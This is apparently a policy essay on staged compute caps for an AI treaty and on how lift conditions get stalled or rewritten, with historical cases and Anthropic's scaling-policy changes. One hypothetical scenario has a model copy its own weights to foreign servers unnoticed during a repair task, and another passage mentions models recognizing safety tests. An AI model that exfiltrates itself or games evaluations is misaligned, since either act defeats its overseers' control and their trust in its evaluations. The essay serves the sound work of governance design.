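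Tying the restrictions to Iran's conduct would have avoided the deadlines. Brookings' *False flag* recounts that in 2015 Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, wanted the restrictions to stay until Iran stopped its aggression against its neighbors, its support for terrorism and its threats to Israel. But inspectors can't measure these things the way they can measure a uranium stock, and Iran would have had little reason to accept limits that its opponents could extend forever.

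Restoring the sanctions didn't bring back the earlier situation either. Iran had accumulated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade, and inspectors have been unable to verify what happened to it since the June 2025 strikes, according to Siasat's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026).

### A ladder for compute caps

A treaty could raise a compute cap from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP and then to 10^26. These numbers are illustrative.

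| | From 10^24 to 10^25 | From 10^25 to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | A safety technique works as researchers predicted on ten existing models of about 10^25 FLOP, and inspectors pass their detection exercises | It works as predicted on the first ten new models trained under the higher cap, and inspectors can also tell permitted runs from forbidden ones |
| Observation period | At least two years from the start of the treaty | At least two years after the fifth new model enters use |
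| Stepping back | After a serious incident, the cap returns to 10^24 | After a serious incident, the cap returns to 10^25, or to 10^24 if smaller models have the same fault |
| Better algorithms | Divide the cap by the measured gain since signing | The same |

The cap rises only once the condition holds and the observation period has ended. The Iran agreement instead used a date or a finding, "whichever is earlier", so restrictions could be lifted on the date without the finding. The later period starts only once developers have put new models into use, because nothing could be learned from two years in which nobody trained a model. For the conditions, Finke suggests that companies build on the tests a model must already pass before release. Passing those tests is necessary but not sufficient for release, and companies would have to make it sufficient.

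Under the draft treaty, an emergency change by the head of the technical body lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. The ladder would reverse this default, as the snapback did, so the lower cap would stay until both governments voted to raise it. To prevent abuse, a standing panel would have 30 days to decide whether the incident meets the treaty's definition. If the panel finds that it doesn't, the cap would go back up. Inspectors would keep their access and funding throughout, so that nobody could restore the limit on paper and then block the monitoring.

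The adjustment for algorithms matters more than the steps themselves. At threefold yearly progress, a fixed cap would loosen by a whole step in about 2.1 years without anybody deciding to allow it. To prevent this, the treaty would count the caps in FLOP at the efficiency of the methods known when governments signed:

cap in actual FLOP = cap in signing-date FLOP / gain in efficiency since signing

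| | Cap in signing-date FLOP | Actual cap if methods improve 3 times a year | Actual cap if they improve 1.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| First step, after 2 years | 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| Second step, after 5 years | 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^25 |

If training efficiency triples each year, the cap on actual compute is lower after five years than it was at the start, even though developers may build models that would have needed a hundred times the original cap at signing. If governments instead raised the cap on actual compute to 10^26 after five years, they would permit 243 times as much effective compute as they had intended.

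The draft treaty's list of approved techniques could reduce disputes over the size of the gain. If the technical body added techniques only when the cap rose, efficiency would change little between steps, and the body could measure each new technique before approving it.

### When the condition is met

Suppose the treaty takes effect in January 2028 and research limits hold algorithmic progress to 1.5 times a year. By late 2029, researchers have published predictions for ten existing models, and an outside team has confirmed all ten. Inspectors have also caught every mock violation in their exercises. In January 2030 the cap rises to 10^25 signing-date FLOP, or 4.4 × 10^24 actual FLOP.

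This is a modest step. According to Scher and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The new models would be somewhat more capable than those but well within what people already know. If all restrictions were lifted at once, the same ten confirmed predictions would have allowed developers to train models of any size.

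For now, developers may offer the new models only through their own servers. They may publish the weights of a 10^25 model once the cap has risen to 10^26, by which time people will have used such models for at least two years.

### When an incident follows a release

In August 2030, a company's model copies its own weights to rented computers abroad while repairing a customer's servers. Nobody notices for nine days. The treaty lists unauthorized self-copying as a serious incident, so the head of the technical body lowers the cap the day the copying is discovered.

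Methods have improved about 2.9-fold since signing, so the cap must fall to about 3.5 × 10^23 actual FLOP to match the original limit. Returning the cap to 10^24 FLOP would allow developers almost three times the effective compute they had at the start.

The company switches the model off for all its customers. Developers stop any run that has passed the lower cap and hand the partly trained weights to inspectors. Resolution 2231 was more lenient, because the returning sanctions didn't apply to contracts companies had already signed under the agreement. A similar exemption for training runs would give developers an incentive to start as many as possible at the first sign that restrictions might return.

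Police seize the rented computers but can't establish whether somebody copied the weights first. The panel confirms the incident, and the cap stays at its lower level until researchers have found the cause and their predictions have held for another year on models with the repair.

### Objections to the ladder

The August incident shows the weakness of stepping back. Governments can forbid the next training run, but they can't recall leaked weights or make researchers forget a published method. For this reason, Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once one exists, governments must control how people run it as well as how they train its successors, which requires more invasive monitoring. A model that can do AI research could also find better algorithms that make up for a lower cap.

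The steps that are hardest to reverse should come last. A company can shut down a model on its own servers within hours, but it cannot recall published weights, so the staged plan delays their publication. The technical body could also keep new training methods confidential until the next stage. If a model proved to have a fault, reimposing restrictions would not undo all the effects of relaxing them, but it would stop developers from making larger models with the same fault.

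Danger might also jump instead of rising smoothly with compute, so good results at 10^25 would be weak evidence of safety at 10^26. A single invention can bring years of progress at once, as the transformer did. Taking four steps of about 3.2-fold instead of two tenfold steps would help somewhat, because developers would be less likely to go far past a dangerous level before anybody noticed. Inspectors could also test each model several times during training and stop the run if its abilities rose unexpectedly.

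Every extra step gives a government another chance to block a safe increase. If each safe step has an 80 percent chance of approval, the chance that all are approved is 64 percent for two steps and 41 percent for four. Testing frequently during training is therefore better than adding many steps. Neither would be enough for superintelligence, because a single failure could be irreversible.

Latecomers could object that incumbents would gain most from the early steps. With today's methods, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 290 days on 10,000 H100s, but about eight years for a country with only 1,000. Incumbents that already had what they wanted might then see no reason to take the later steps. The treaty could reserve some of the first runs under each new cap for latecomers, on chips that the incumbents provide, and could bar any further increase in the cap until those runs had finished.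 Incumbents would then lose something by breaking their promises, whereas the United States lost little by leaving the Iran agreement.

Finally, each step may look harmless compared with the last, even if the steps together add a risk that governments would have rejected at the start. Governments could guard against this by agreeing on a limit for the total added risk when they sign the treaty. If they accepted a total of 1 in 1,000 and estimated that the first step had added 6 in 10,000, the second could add no more than 4 in 10,000. Because such estimates are unreliable, the treaty should also state the highest cap it allows. Above 10^26 FLOP, inspectors would have few or no existing models of similar size to study, so governments should have to negotiate a new agreement before going further.

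## Changing the condition after it is agreed

Raising a cap in stages achieves little if a government can rewrite the condition for the next stage just as developers are about to meet it. The government may have a good reason, for instance because researchers have learned that models recognize the agreed test. Rivals will still suspect it of moving the target, and three questions can help them judge:

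- Did the government propose the change before it knew the result?
- Would it have proposed the same change if the result had gone the other way?
- Does the new condition bind the government that proposed it?

Suppose inspectors catch all 29 mock violations in their exercises, and a government then asks for 59 exercises. The government is probably stalling, because it would be unlikely to have asked for more if the inspectors had failed. A request to correct a scoring error is different, because an honest government would want the correction whichever side it favored. The timing of a request is weak evidence of stalling by itself, since people often discover a fault in a test only by using it. Asking who is bound helps identify a government that demands access to its rival's data centers but refuses the same access to its own.

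A government has four main ways to move the target.

| Method | Example under a compute cap |
|---|---|
| Reinterpreting a term | After 80 percent of experts agree, it says that "consensus" means near unanimity |
| Adding a condition | After the safety tests succeed, it also asks for progress on unemployment |
| Withholding certification | It doesn't dispute the evidence but never agrees to a vote |
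| Changing the measurement | It replaces a benchmark on which a technique does well with one on which it does badly |

Negotiators can also accidentally create an opportunity to stall. Finke points out that if restrictions end only once a particular state has joined a global AI project, that state gains considerable influence over whether the restrictions continue. It could withhold certification just by staying out.

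### Why stalling can pay

Suppose a government gains G from each year that a restriction continues, but loses C, through retaliation or lost trust, if others conclude that it is stalling. If they will conclude this with probability q, stalling for a year pays when

G > qC

The table assumes that G is $20 billion and C is $100 billion. The probabilities are illustrative.

| Condition | Chance that others conclude it is stalling | Expected cost | Net result of stalling for a year |
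|---|---|---|---|
| "Inspectors detect 29 of 29 mock violations" | 80% | $80 billion | Loses $60 billion |
| "Verification is mature" | 10% | $10 billion | Gains $10 billion |

With these figures, stalling is worthwhile whenever q is below 20 percent. A government that expects to gain from delay will therefore prefer terms that it can interpret itself. Vague terms do it little harm because the restriction stays in force during the argument, so the delay hurts whoever wants to resume development. Vague wording can also cover discoveries that nobody foresaw, so it isn't proof of bad faith.

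A drawback of vague terms is that the other side may stop trying to meet them. If meeting a condition would cost a country $30 billion and lifting the restriction is worth $100 billion to it, the country will make the effort only if it sees at least a 30 percent chance that the restriction will then be lifted. The government imposing the restriction may not mind losing the other side's compliance if it values the restriction more.

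### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

The United Nations banned nearly all trade with Iraq after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, Security Council Resolution 687 set different conditions for lifting the bans on Iraq's exports and imports. Countries could buy Iraqi exports, mainly oil, once the Council had approved a compensation program and agreed that Iraq had completed its disarmament, which covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and long-range missiles. The Council would regularly review the ban on sales to Iraq in light of the Iraqi government's "policies and practices", a phrase that could mean almost anything.

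The export condition was fairly precise, but it depended on the Council's agreement, which the United States could veto. Seven weeks later, President George H. W. Bush said he didn't want to lift the sanctions while Saddam Hussein was in power. In March 1997, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said the United States disagreed with countries that wanted to lift the sanctions if Iraq met its weapons obligations. That November, after Iraq expelled American inspectors, President Bill Clinton said the sanctions would last "until the end of time or as long as he [Saddam] lasts".

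These officials added a condition that the Council had never adopted, Saddam's departure, rather than disputing what disarmament meant. They could enforce it by withholding their agreement. Bush spoke when inspections had barely begun, so he wasn't reacting to their results, but he would apparently have kept the sanctions whatever the inspectors found.

Iraq also gave the United States legitimate grounds for refusing to lift sanctions. It hid its biological weapons program until 1995 and repeatedly obstructed inspectors, so the United States never had to veto a finding of full compliance. But Iraq had less reason to cooperate once American officials said disarmament would not be enough.

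Inspectors left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq. A year later, the Council rewrote the terms in Resolution 1284, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining. Iraq would now have to cooperate "in all respects" with a new inspection body for 120 days and make progress on the main remaining disarmament tasks. This was easier than completing disarmament, but the reward was smaller because the Council would suspend the sanctions for only 120 days at a time, and a single veto could block each renewal. Iraq rejected the offer and did not readmit inspectors until late 2002.

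The Council ended the trade sanctions in May 2003, weeks after an American-led invasion toppled Iraq's government. The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States sent to look for the weapons, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. Iraq had therefore met much of the original condition years earlier, but its deception made this very hard to prove.

### The Jackson-Vanik amendment

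In the Jackson-Vanik amendment to the Trade Act of 1974, Congress denied normal tariffs to communist countries that restricted emigration. The amendment mainly targeted the Soviet Union, which was preventing many Jews from leaving. Presidents could waive it for a year at a time or report that a country fully complied.

Russia received normal tariffs under a waiver in 1992, and in 1994 Clinton found it in full compliance. Later presidents kept reporting that it complied, but only Congress could permanently release Russia from the law. Members of Congress used this power to raise other disputes, including Russian limits on American poultry and Russia's record on human rights. Congress released Russia in December 2012, 18 years after Clinton's finding.

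The condition's weakness was its legal effect, because a finding of compliance brought only provisional relief and left Congress free to attach new demands. Nobody had changed the definition of free emigration or seriously disputed that Russia met it. Congress also had little to lose from delay until August 2012, when Russia joined the WTO. American exporters then stood to miss out on Russia's new trade commitments unless the United States gave Russia permanent normal trade treatment. Even so, Congress lifted the restriction in the same act that imposed new sanctions on Russian officials over the death in custody of the tax adviser Sergei Magnitsky.

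The delay did limited harm, since Russia had normal tariffs throughout. An AI treaty that gave a complying country only yearly permission to train larger models would harm that country more, because companies would hesitate to build data centers they might be unable to use the next year.

### Anthropic's policy

AI companies mostly gain from fewer restrictions, so they have an incentive to loosen a condition that is about to bind them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented case. In the first version, from September 2023, the company committed to stricter safeguards as its models crossed set capability thresholds, and to pausing if it couldn't put those safeguards in place.

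Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to the policy. The table draws on that log and on the longer one in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Date | Change | Circumstances | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full evaluations every six months instead of three | It had just finished a round three days late | Rushing made the tests worse |
| May 2025 | Its next security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | It put that standard into effect the same month | Few employees could steal a model, and jailbreaks were the likelier danger |
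| February 2026 | No pledge to pause, and a higher threshold for automated AI research | It was finding the old threshold hard to rule out | Competitors might not pause, and preset thresholds had proved ambiguous |
| May 2026 | The threshold for novel weapons requires a model that can replace world-leading specialists | Its models already passed most quick biology tests | The new wording fits the threat better |

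Each reason is plausible, but every change in the table loosened a requirement that was already a burden or might soon become one. The February change is the most important. A model would have crossed the old threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On February 10, the company reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the threshold with one based on doubling the pace of AI progress. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had previously used this definition for the higher of its two AI research thresholds. Anthropic also dropped its promise to produce the written safety argument that the lower threshold would have required.

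Anthropic changed the policy before reaching the higher levels, as its announcement stresses (Anthropic, 2026), but it could see one threshold approaching. Its main argument, which doesn't depend on any test result, is that if a careful company pauses alone, less careful ones will set the pace. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor) quotes one executive as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". But competitors were already a concern in 2023, and Anthropic would have had less reason to act on that concern if its models had still been far below the thresholds. The revised policy also binds Anthropic less than the industry-wide standards it recommends would, and Anthropic says it can't promise to follow those standards alone.

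Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the loss of the pledge, then came to see the new policy more favorably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. Anthropic had also broadened the earlier policy's escape clause in its second version, so that it could reduce its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They add that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger a pause.

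Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which relies on another organization's account of Anthropic's share filing, reports that by November 10, 2026, the company had changed the filing to state that it "has met" its threshold for accelerated AI development. Anthropic had revised that threshold again in April and July but still declared that it had met it. This counts against the suspicion that it would keep redefining the threshold to avoid crossing it. But the declaration had milder consequences for Anthropic than it would have had under the old pledge, and investors may have welcomed it.

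The current policy still promises to delay development, with an unusual lift condition. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it leads in highly capable AI, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The restriction can therefore end because a competitor has caught up, even if the danger is unchanged, and Anthropic itself judges whether the condition is met. The company can also delay without having promised to. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it has moved the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve safety and security.

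The rewording of the weapons threshold is harder to classify. The old version covered models that could significantly help groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new one requires a model to substitute for scarce specialists, which is harder to meet. But Anthropic also lowered the required scale of harm from "far beyond" catastrophes such as COVID-19 to comparable or worse, which makes the threshold easier to meet. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the company called the change a clarification.

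An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination*, agrees with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.1 probably doesn't cross the reworded threshold. It also finds that the judgment may have rested on fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons, and that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of these risks. When so few people judge whether a model crosses a threshold, a small change in wording could change the outcome without anyone outside the company noticing.

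### The AGI clause

OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to change a condition and eventually gave up on measuring it. From 2019, Microsoft's commercial rights covered only technology that OpenAI developed before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026) traces the clause's later versions in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

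Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but a company could earn $100 billion from products that fall short of AGI, or build AGI and earn nothing from it at first.

OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, since Microsoft would lose rights, and Microsoft stood to gain from disputing the declaration. In October 2025, they agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration. According to Microsoft (2025), OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments would continue until the panel verified AGI. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before the declaration, compute thresholds would also apply to its models. The agreement therefore included a private compute limit and a condition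 for lifting it, though the limit was well above the size of the leading systems at the time.

The panel made the judgment more impartial without making AGI easier to define. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later, they agreed that the payments would run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap (Microsoft, 2026). Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that it is gone.

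This looks like an honest revision. Nobody had declared AGI, and the change needed both companies' agreement. OpenAI became free to sell through any cloud provider, and Microsoft no longer risked losing its income from the deal if AGI was declared. They could replace the condition with a date because they were using it to divide money, not to judge whether a danger had passed.

### Drafting against stalling

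Governments could freeze the definitions and tests for each stage when it begins, so that any revision applies only to the next stage. A country that had started building data centers to meet a published condition would then know that it would not change. Anthropic's policy lacks this protection. The company's board approves changes after consulting a trust that oversees the company, and Anthropic may publish a new version as late as the day it takes effect.

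Reference data would show whether a new test is stricter or looser than the old one. The parties could deposit copies of the tests and of ten existing models with a neutral body when they sign, along with the agreed result for each model. Anyone who proposed a new test would have to run it on the same ten models. If six models passed the old test and only two of those passed the new one, everyone could see that the new test was stricter and ask for evidence that the other four were dangerous.

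Besides setting a deadline for answering, a treaty could require a government that refuses certification to publish its reasons, and bar it from later raising objections it could have raised then. This would make reinterpretation and added conditions easier to spot, which would increase q in the payoff comparison. It would do less against a government that loses nothing by being spotted. For example, American officials said openly that disarmament would not end the sanctions on Iraq, and the sanctions continued.

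Against such a government, the default matters more than the definitions. The Council could have written Resolution 687 so that the export ban ended 60 days after inspectors certified disarmament, unless the Council voted to keep it. The United States would then have needed eight other votes and no veto from Russia, China or France to keep the ban. This would not have lifted the whole ban in the 1990s, because the inspectors never certified full disarmament. But the IAEA reported in 1997 that it had found no sign that Iraq could still produce significant amounts of nuclear material for weapons. If the resolution had eased the ban in steps, one for each type of weapon, Iraq could have earned partial relief and would have had more reason to cooperate on the rest.

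Frozen terms also become outdated, and Anthropic's experience supports this objection. Its models eventually passed most of its quick biology tests, so a good score was no longer very informative. It supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. In 2024 it stopped requiring a fixed sixfold safety margin between its tests and a dangerous capability, because nobody could yet say confidently how large the margin should be. A treaty that had frozen these methods for five years would have forced inspectors to keep using them.

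International law makes it hard for a country to escape an outdated treaty term. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, a country can invoke an unforeseen change only if the original circumstances were an essential basis of its consent and the change radically transforms its remaining obligations. A treaty therefore needs its own rule for revising terms. Freezing terms for one stage at a time is a reasonable compromise if each stage is short. Inspectors could also apply the old and new versions of a term side by side for a year, as Anthropic could have done with its weapons threshold, and publish both results.

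Some faults need to be fixed before the next stage. If researchers found that models had recognized the agreed safety test, for instance, a standing panel could suspend the test for 90 days while it checked the finding, and the cap would stay unchanged. If the panel confirmed the fault, it would choose a replacement from a list that the parties had approved in advance, so the government that reported the fault would have no say in which test came next.

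## Conditions that were never met

Even if nobody changes a condition, it can stay unmet for decades. A 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests has still not taken effect because some of the countries that must ratify it have not done so. A ban on commercial whaling that was due for review by 1990 is still in force. Since 1976, California has refused new nuclear plants until there is an approved way to dispose of their waste. These cases were chosen because their conditions stayed unmet, so they can't be used to estimate how often conditions fail, but they help explain why.

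Meeting the test ban's condition would start a restriction, while meeting either of the other two would end one. In each case nothing changes until the condition is met, so anyone who prefers the current situation only has to wait.

None of the nine treaties Finke surveyed ends on a finding that the danger has passed, but some name other events that end them. START, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, was to last 15 years unless a later agreement replaced it. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 ended for every member two years after any one gave notice, as Japan did in 1934. Nine treaties are a small sample, and Finke looked only at how a whole treaty ends. Negotiators more often write conditions for starting a treaty or for changing one measure under it.

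### The nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. It will take effect 180 days after 44 named states have ratified it. The list covers states that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors, so the ban could not begin until every country that might soon be able to build a bomb had joined. India opposed this clause in 1996 as unprecedented in multilateral practice, according to UNODA's *History of the Treaty*.

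Nine of the 44 ratifications were missing in 2026, according to a table in CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed the treaty but not ratified it. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Indonesia was the most recent of the 44 states to ratify, in 2012.

Several holdouts are waiting for one another. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999. Barack Obama promised in 2009 to seek the Senate's consent "immediately and aggressively", but did not, according to the Arms Control Association. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation published the view that China would probably ratify if the United States did. Pakistan has tied its position to India's, and Egypt has tied its position to Israel's nuclear program.

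Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023, when Vladimir Putin said Russia should mirror the American position. It remains a signatory and said it would keep its monitoring stations running. A declaration on the Japanese foreign ministry's website expresses regret over the revocation without naming Russia. The treaty is therefore further from taking effect than it was in 2012. If an AI treaty required several governments to approve a higher compute cap, it could prevent such reversals by barring governments from withdrawing their approval before the vote was complete.

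A long list of required states is hard to satisfy even if none of them is hostile. If each of the 44 states had a 95 percent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance of all 44 ratifying would be 0.95^44, or about 10 percent. Even at 99 percent each, it would be only about 64 percent. The treaty lets states that have ratified it hold conferences on how to speed up ratification, and the fourteenth took place in 2025, but these conferences can't remove a country from the list.

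Once the treaty is in force, a member may leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2026), so fear of being trapped doesn't explain the delay very well. The holdouts would rather keep the option to test, or save their ratification for bargaining.

Meanwhile, governments have built most of the system for verifying the ban. By the end of 2025, 293 of the 321 planned monitoring stations (91 percent) were certified. The stations monitor for explosions underground, underwater and in the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The treaty's preparatory organization had 325 staff and a 2025 budget of about $139 million. The system shows signs of strain. Some equipment is reaching the end of its useful life, and members had paid about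 84 percent of their 2025 dues by the end of the year, compared with about 95 percent a year earlier.

The test-ban treaty has been of some use even though the condition for its taking effect remains unmet. From 1999 through 2025, only North Korea announced a nuclear test. But nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty takes effect, so inspectors can only rehearse. The CTBTO planned a large field exercise in Namibia for 2026, the first of its kind since 2014. Such a delay would hamper an AI inspectorate more, because a seismometer can detect an explosion in another country, but inspectors usually need access to a data center to learn what it is computing.

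### The whaling moratorium

The International Whaling Commission sets catch limits for its member countries. In 1982 it set all commercial limits to zero from the 1985/86 season, partly because scientists lacked the information to calculate safe limits with the method then in use. The Commission promised to review the decision's effects "by 1990 at the latest" and then "consider" other limits, but it did not have to adopt any.

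The scientists produced what had been missing. Their Revised Management Procedure calculates a catch limit from past catches and repeated surveys of the number of whales. Japan's RMP Team's *Catch limits for western North Pacific sei, Bryde's and common minke whales* gives its main numbers:

- If a stock is estimated to be below 54 percent of carrying capacity, the number of whales its waters can support, the catch limit is zero.
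- Above that level, the procedure aims for a stock at 60, 66 or 72 percent of carrying capacity after 100 years. Managers choose which.
- The target is a median. In simulations of a slow-growing stock, half the runs end above it and half below.

The scientists tested the procedure in simulations with a wide range of errors and environmental changes. The resulting limits are low. Japan's team used the 60 percent target, the least strict of the three, and calculated a limit of 174 sei whales a year, or 0.5 percent of an estimated stock of 34,718.

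This procedure is close to what an AI treaty would need: an indicator, a threshold and a tested rule connecting them to a limit. In 1994 the International Whaling Commission (IWC) accepted it as the main scientific part of a larger scheme. But the IWC's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) also barred anyone from using it until the remaining parts, including an inspection system, were in the Commission's binding rules. The moratorium stayed in place while the list of requirements grew.

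| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1997 | The Commission told its scientists not to consider applying the procedure to Southern Hemisphere minke whales without its instruction |
| 1998 | It agreed to subtract other known human-caused deaths, such as ship strikes, from commercial catch limits |
| 2001 to 2004 | Members negotiated over observers, ship tracking, DNA registers, animal welfare and costs |
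| 2005 | Japan's proposal to adopt a full scheme and lift the moratorium failed, with 23 votes for and 29 against |
| 2006 | The working group reported an impasse, and the Commission planned no further formal work |
| 2018 | Members declared that commercial whaling was no longer a necessary economic activity, and Japan announced that it would leave |
| 2019 | Japan left on June 30 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day |

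Any change to the catch limits needs three-quarters of the votes cast, a rule that made the moratorium hard to adopt and later hard to lift. Japan would have needed 39 of the 52 votes in 2005. In 2006 a nonbinding declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary passed 33 to 32, which left the moratorium in place.

Supporters of whaling regard this history as obstruction. Goodman (2017) argues in *Evolution of the IWC Scientific Committee* that the moratorium was temporary, at least on its face, and that the Commission's scientists never advised that conservation required it. He writes that opponents of whaling recruited new members to get the three-quarters majority in 1982, then used resolutions, which need only a simple majority, to direct the scientists toward other subjects, such as whale watching and ship strikes. Goodman has been a member of Japan's delegation since 1998, so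 he is hardly neutral, but the 1997 instruction supports his account because it prevented scientists from calculating limits that members might have found hard to reject.

Opponents of whaling can reply that an organization may change its purpose. The 1946 whaling convention was meant to conserve whales and so make possible the "orderly development of the whaling industry". By the early 1990s, newer ideas about the law of the sea and precaution had profoundly changed how members interpreted it, according to Gambell's *International Management of Whales and Whaling* (1993). Some members now object to the hunt itself, and no estimate of whale numbers could satisfy that objection. The British government, for example, opposes all whaling except limited subsistence hunting by indigenous peoples (UK Government, *The International Whaling Commission*).

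Each reading fits part of the record. The demand for inspections was legitimate. By 1994 the Commission knew that the Soviet Union had significantly under-reported its catches, including those of protected blue whales, so even a government that wanted whaling to resume would have had good reason to ask for inspections. It's harder to defend a government's negotiating for years over observers and DNA registers if it would have voted no whatever the result. Members were entitled to decide that they no longer wanted a whaling industry, but the honest course was to say so, as the majority did in 2018, and to try to amend the convention.

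Keeping the ban meant losing Japan as a member. Japan now sets its own catch limits using the Commission's procedure, according to the Fisheries Agency of Japan, but the Commission no longer has a say in them. Japan also stopped hunting in the Antarctic when it left, so the whales there may have benefited. The remaining members have moved further from lifting the ban, and in 2024 they adopted a resolution to strengthen it (Presseportal, *IWC meeting strengthens whaling moratorium*, 2024).

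The same could happen to an AI treaty if governments capped compute for fear of losing control of AI and later kept the cap because of unemployment. A government that had accepted the cap only as a safety measure would then have reason to leave the treaty. The treaty could list its purposes and require a separate vote to adopt any new one, so that members could not add a purpose while judging the evidence on safety.

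### California's nuclear law

A 1976 California law bars the state from approving a new nuclear plant until its energy commission finds that a federal agency has approved a demonstrated technology for permanently disposing of high-level waste. Because this condition is in a state statute, no foreign government could block it. The commission reviewed the evidence in 1978 and found that the condition had not been met. The law exempted plants already under way, including Diablo Canyon, which still operates.

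Two utilities argued that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety, but the US Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983 in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission*. The Court accepted California's explanation that the law's purpose was economic, because without a way to dispose of waste, plants might have to close early or become unpredictably expensive. It added that a state ban based on radiation safety would have been invalid. The law's condition appears to measure a danger, but it survived because California justified it on economic grounds.

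Congress promised in 1982 that the federal government would begin taking the waste in 1998. It later chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to study. The Department of Energy applied for a license in 2008, then tried to withdraw the application in 2010 after strong opposition from Nevada. Federal safety reviewers finished their evaluation in 2015 and found that the proposal met most technical requirements, but the department lacked the necessary land and water rights. In 2026 there was still no licensed site, and California's condition remained unmet after 50 years.

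The federal government has a strong reason to solve the problem, since it has paid utilities more than $10 billion in damages for failing to collect their waste. But it does not need to satisfy California, and Nevada would bear the burden of a solution while other states got most of the benefit. Finland has built a deep repository for spent fuel, but it doesn't count because California's law requires approval by an American agency.

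This condition may be working as intended. The waste still has nowhere permanent to go, which is the problem the law describes, so the length of California's restriction doesn't prove that it is unnecessary. People who think the benefits of nuclear power outweigh this problem can ask legislators to change the law. Wisconsin repealed a similar condition in 2016, and Kentucky replaced its requirement for permanent disposal with one for a storage plan in 2017, although neither state's original condition had been met.

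### The Kyoto trigger

Governments did meet the condition in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited industrialized countries' greenhouse gas emissions. The treaty would take effect 90 days after at least 55 states had ratified it, including industrialized countries that together produced at least 55 percent of all industrialized countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for 36.1 percent of those emissions and Russia for 17.4 percent.

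| Industrialized countries that ratify | Share of the group's 1990 emissions | Enough? |
|---|---|---|
| All except Russia | 82.6% | Yes |
| All except the United States | 63.9% | Yes |
| All except both | 46.5% | No |

No country could block the Kyoto Protocol alone, but after President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, it could not take effect without Russia, which gave Russia a veto. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to support Russia's entry into the WTO, and in return Putin promised the same day to speed up ratification. Russia also stood to profit from selling emission allowances it didn't need because its emissions had collapsed along with Soviet industry. It ratified that November, and the protocol took effect in February 2005.

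The formula worked because it named no specific country and because the last country needed to meet it had something to gain. But it also let the protocol take effect without the group's largest emitter, which made the limits much less effective. A similar rule could raise a compute cap once members with 55 percent of the world's AI computing power agreed. A country with more than 45 percent would still have a veto, and one with less might leave if the others overruled it.

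### What kept the conditions unmet

Any of 44 named states could block the test ban. The United States and China would probably insist on a veto over any AI treaty, but they need not extend it to others. The treaty should name only the states without which the restrictions would collapse, and count the rest by votes or by computing power. If the United States and China are each waiting for the other to approve the treaty first, as they may be with the test ban, they could deposit their approvals with a neutral body that releases both together.

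The International Whaling Commission did not have to decide whether to end the whaling moratorium. It could review the moratorium every year, reach no conclusion and leave it in place. The sanctions on Iraq and the Jackson-Vanik amendment had the same fault, since meeting the stated condition did not oblige anyone to act. The Iran agreement avoided this by scheduling relief even without a finding, but as a result some restrictions were lifted while Iran was in breach. An AI treaty should therefore require a recorded vote by the deadline for answering a request to raise the cap.

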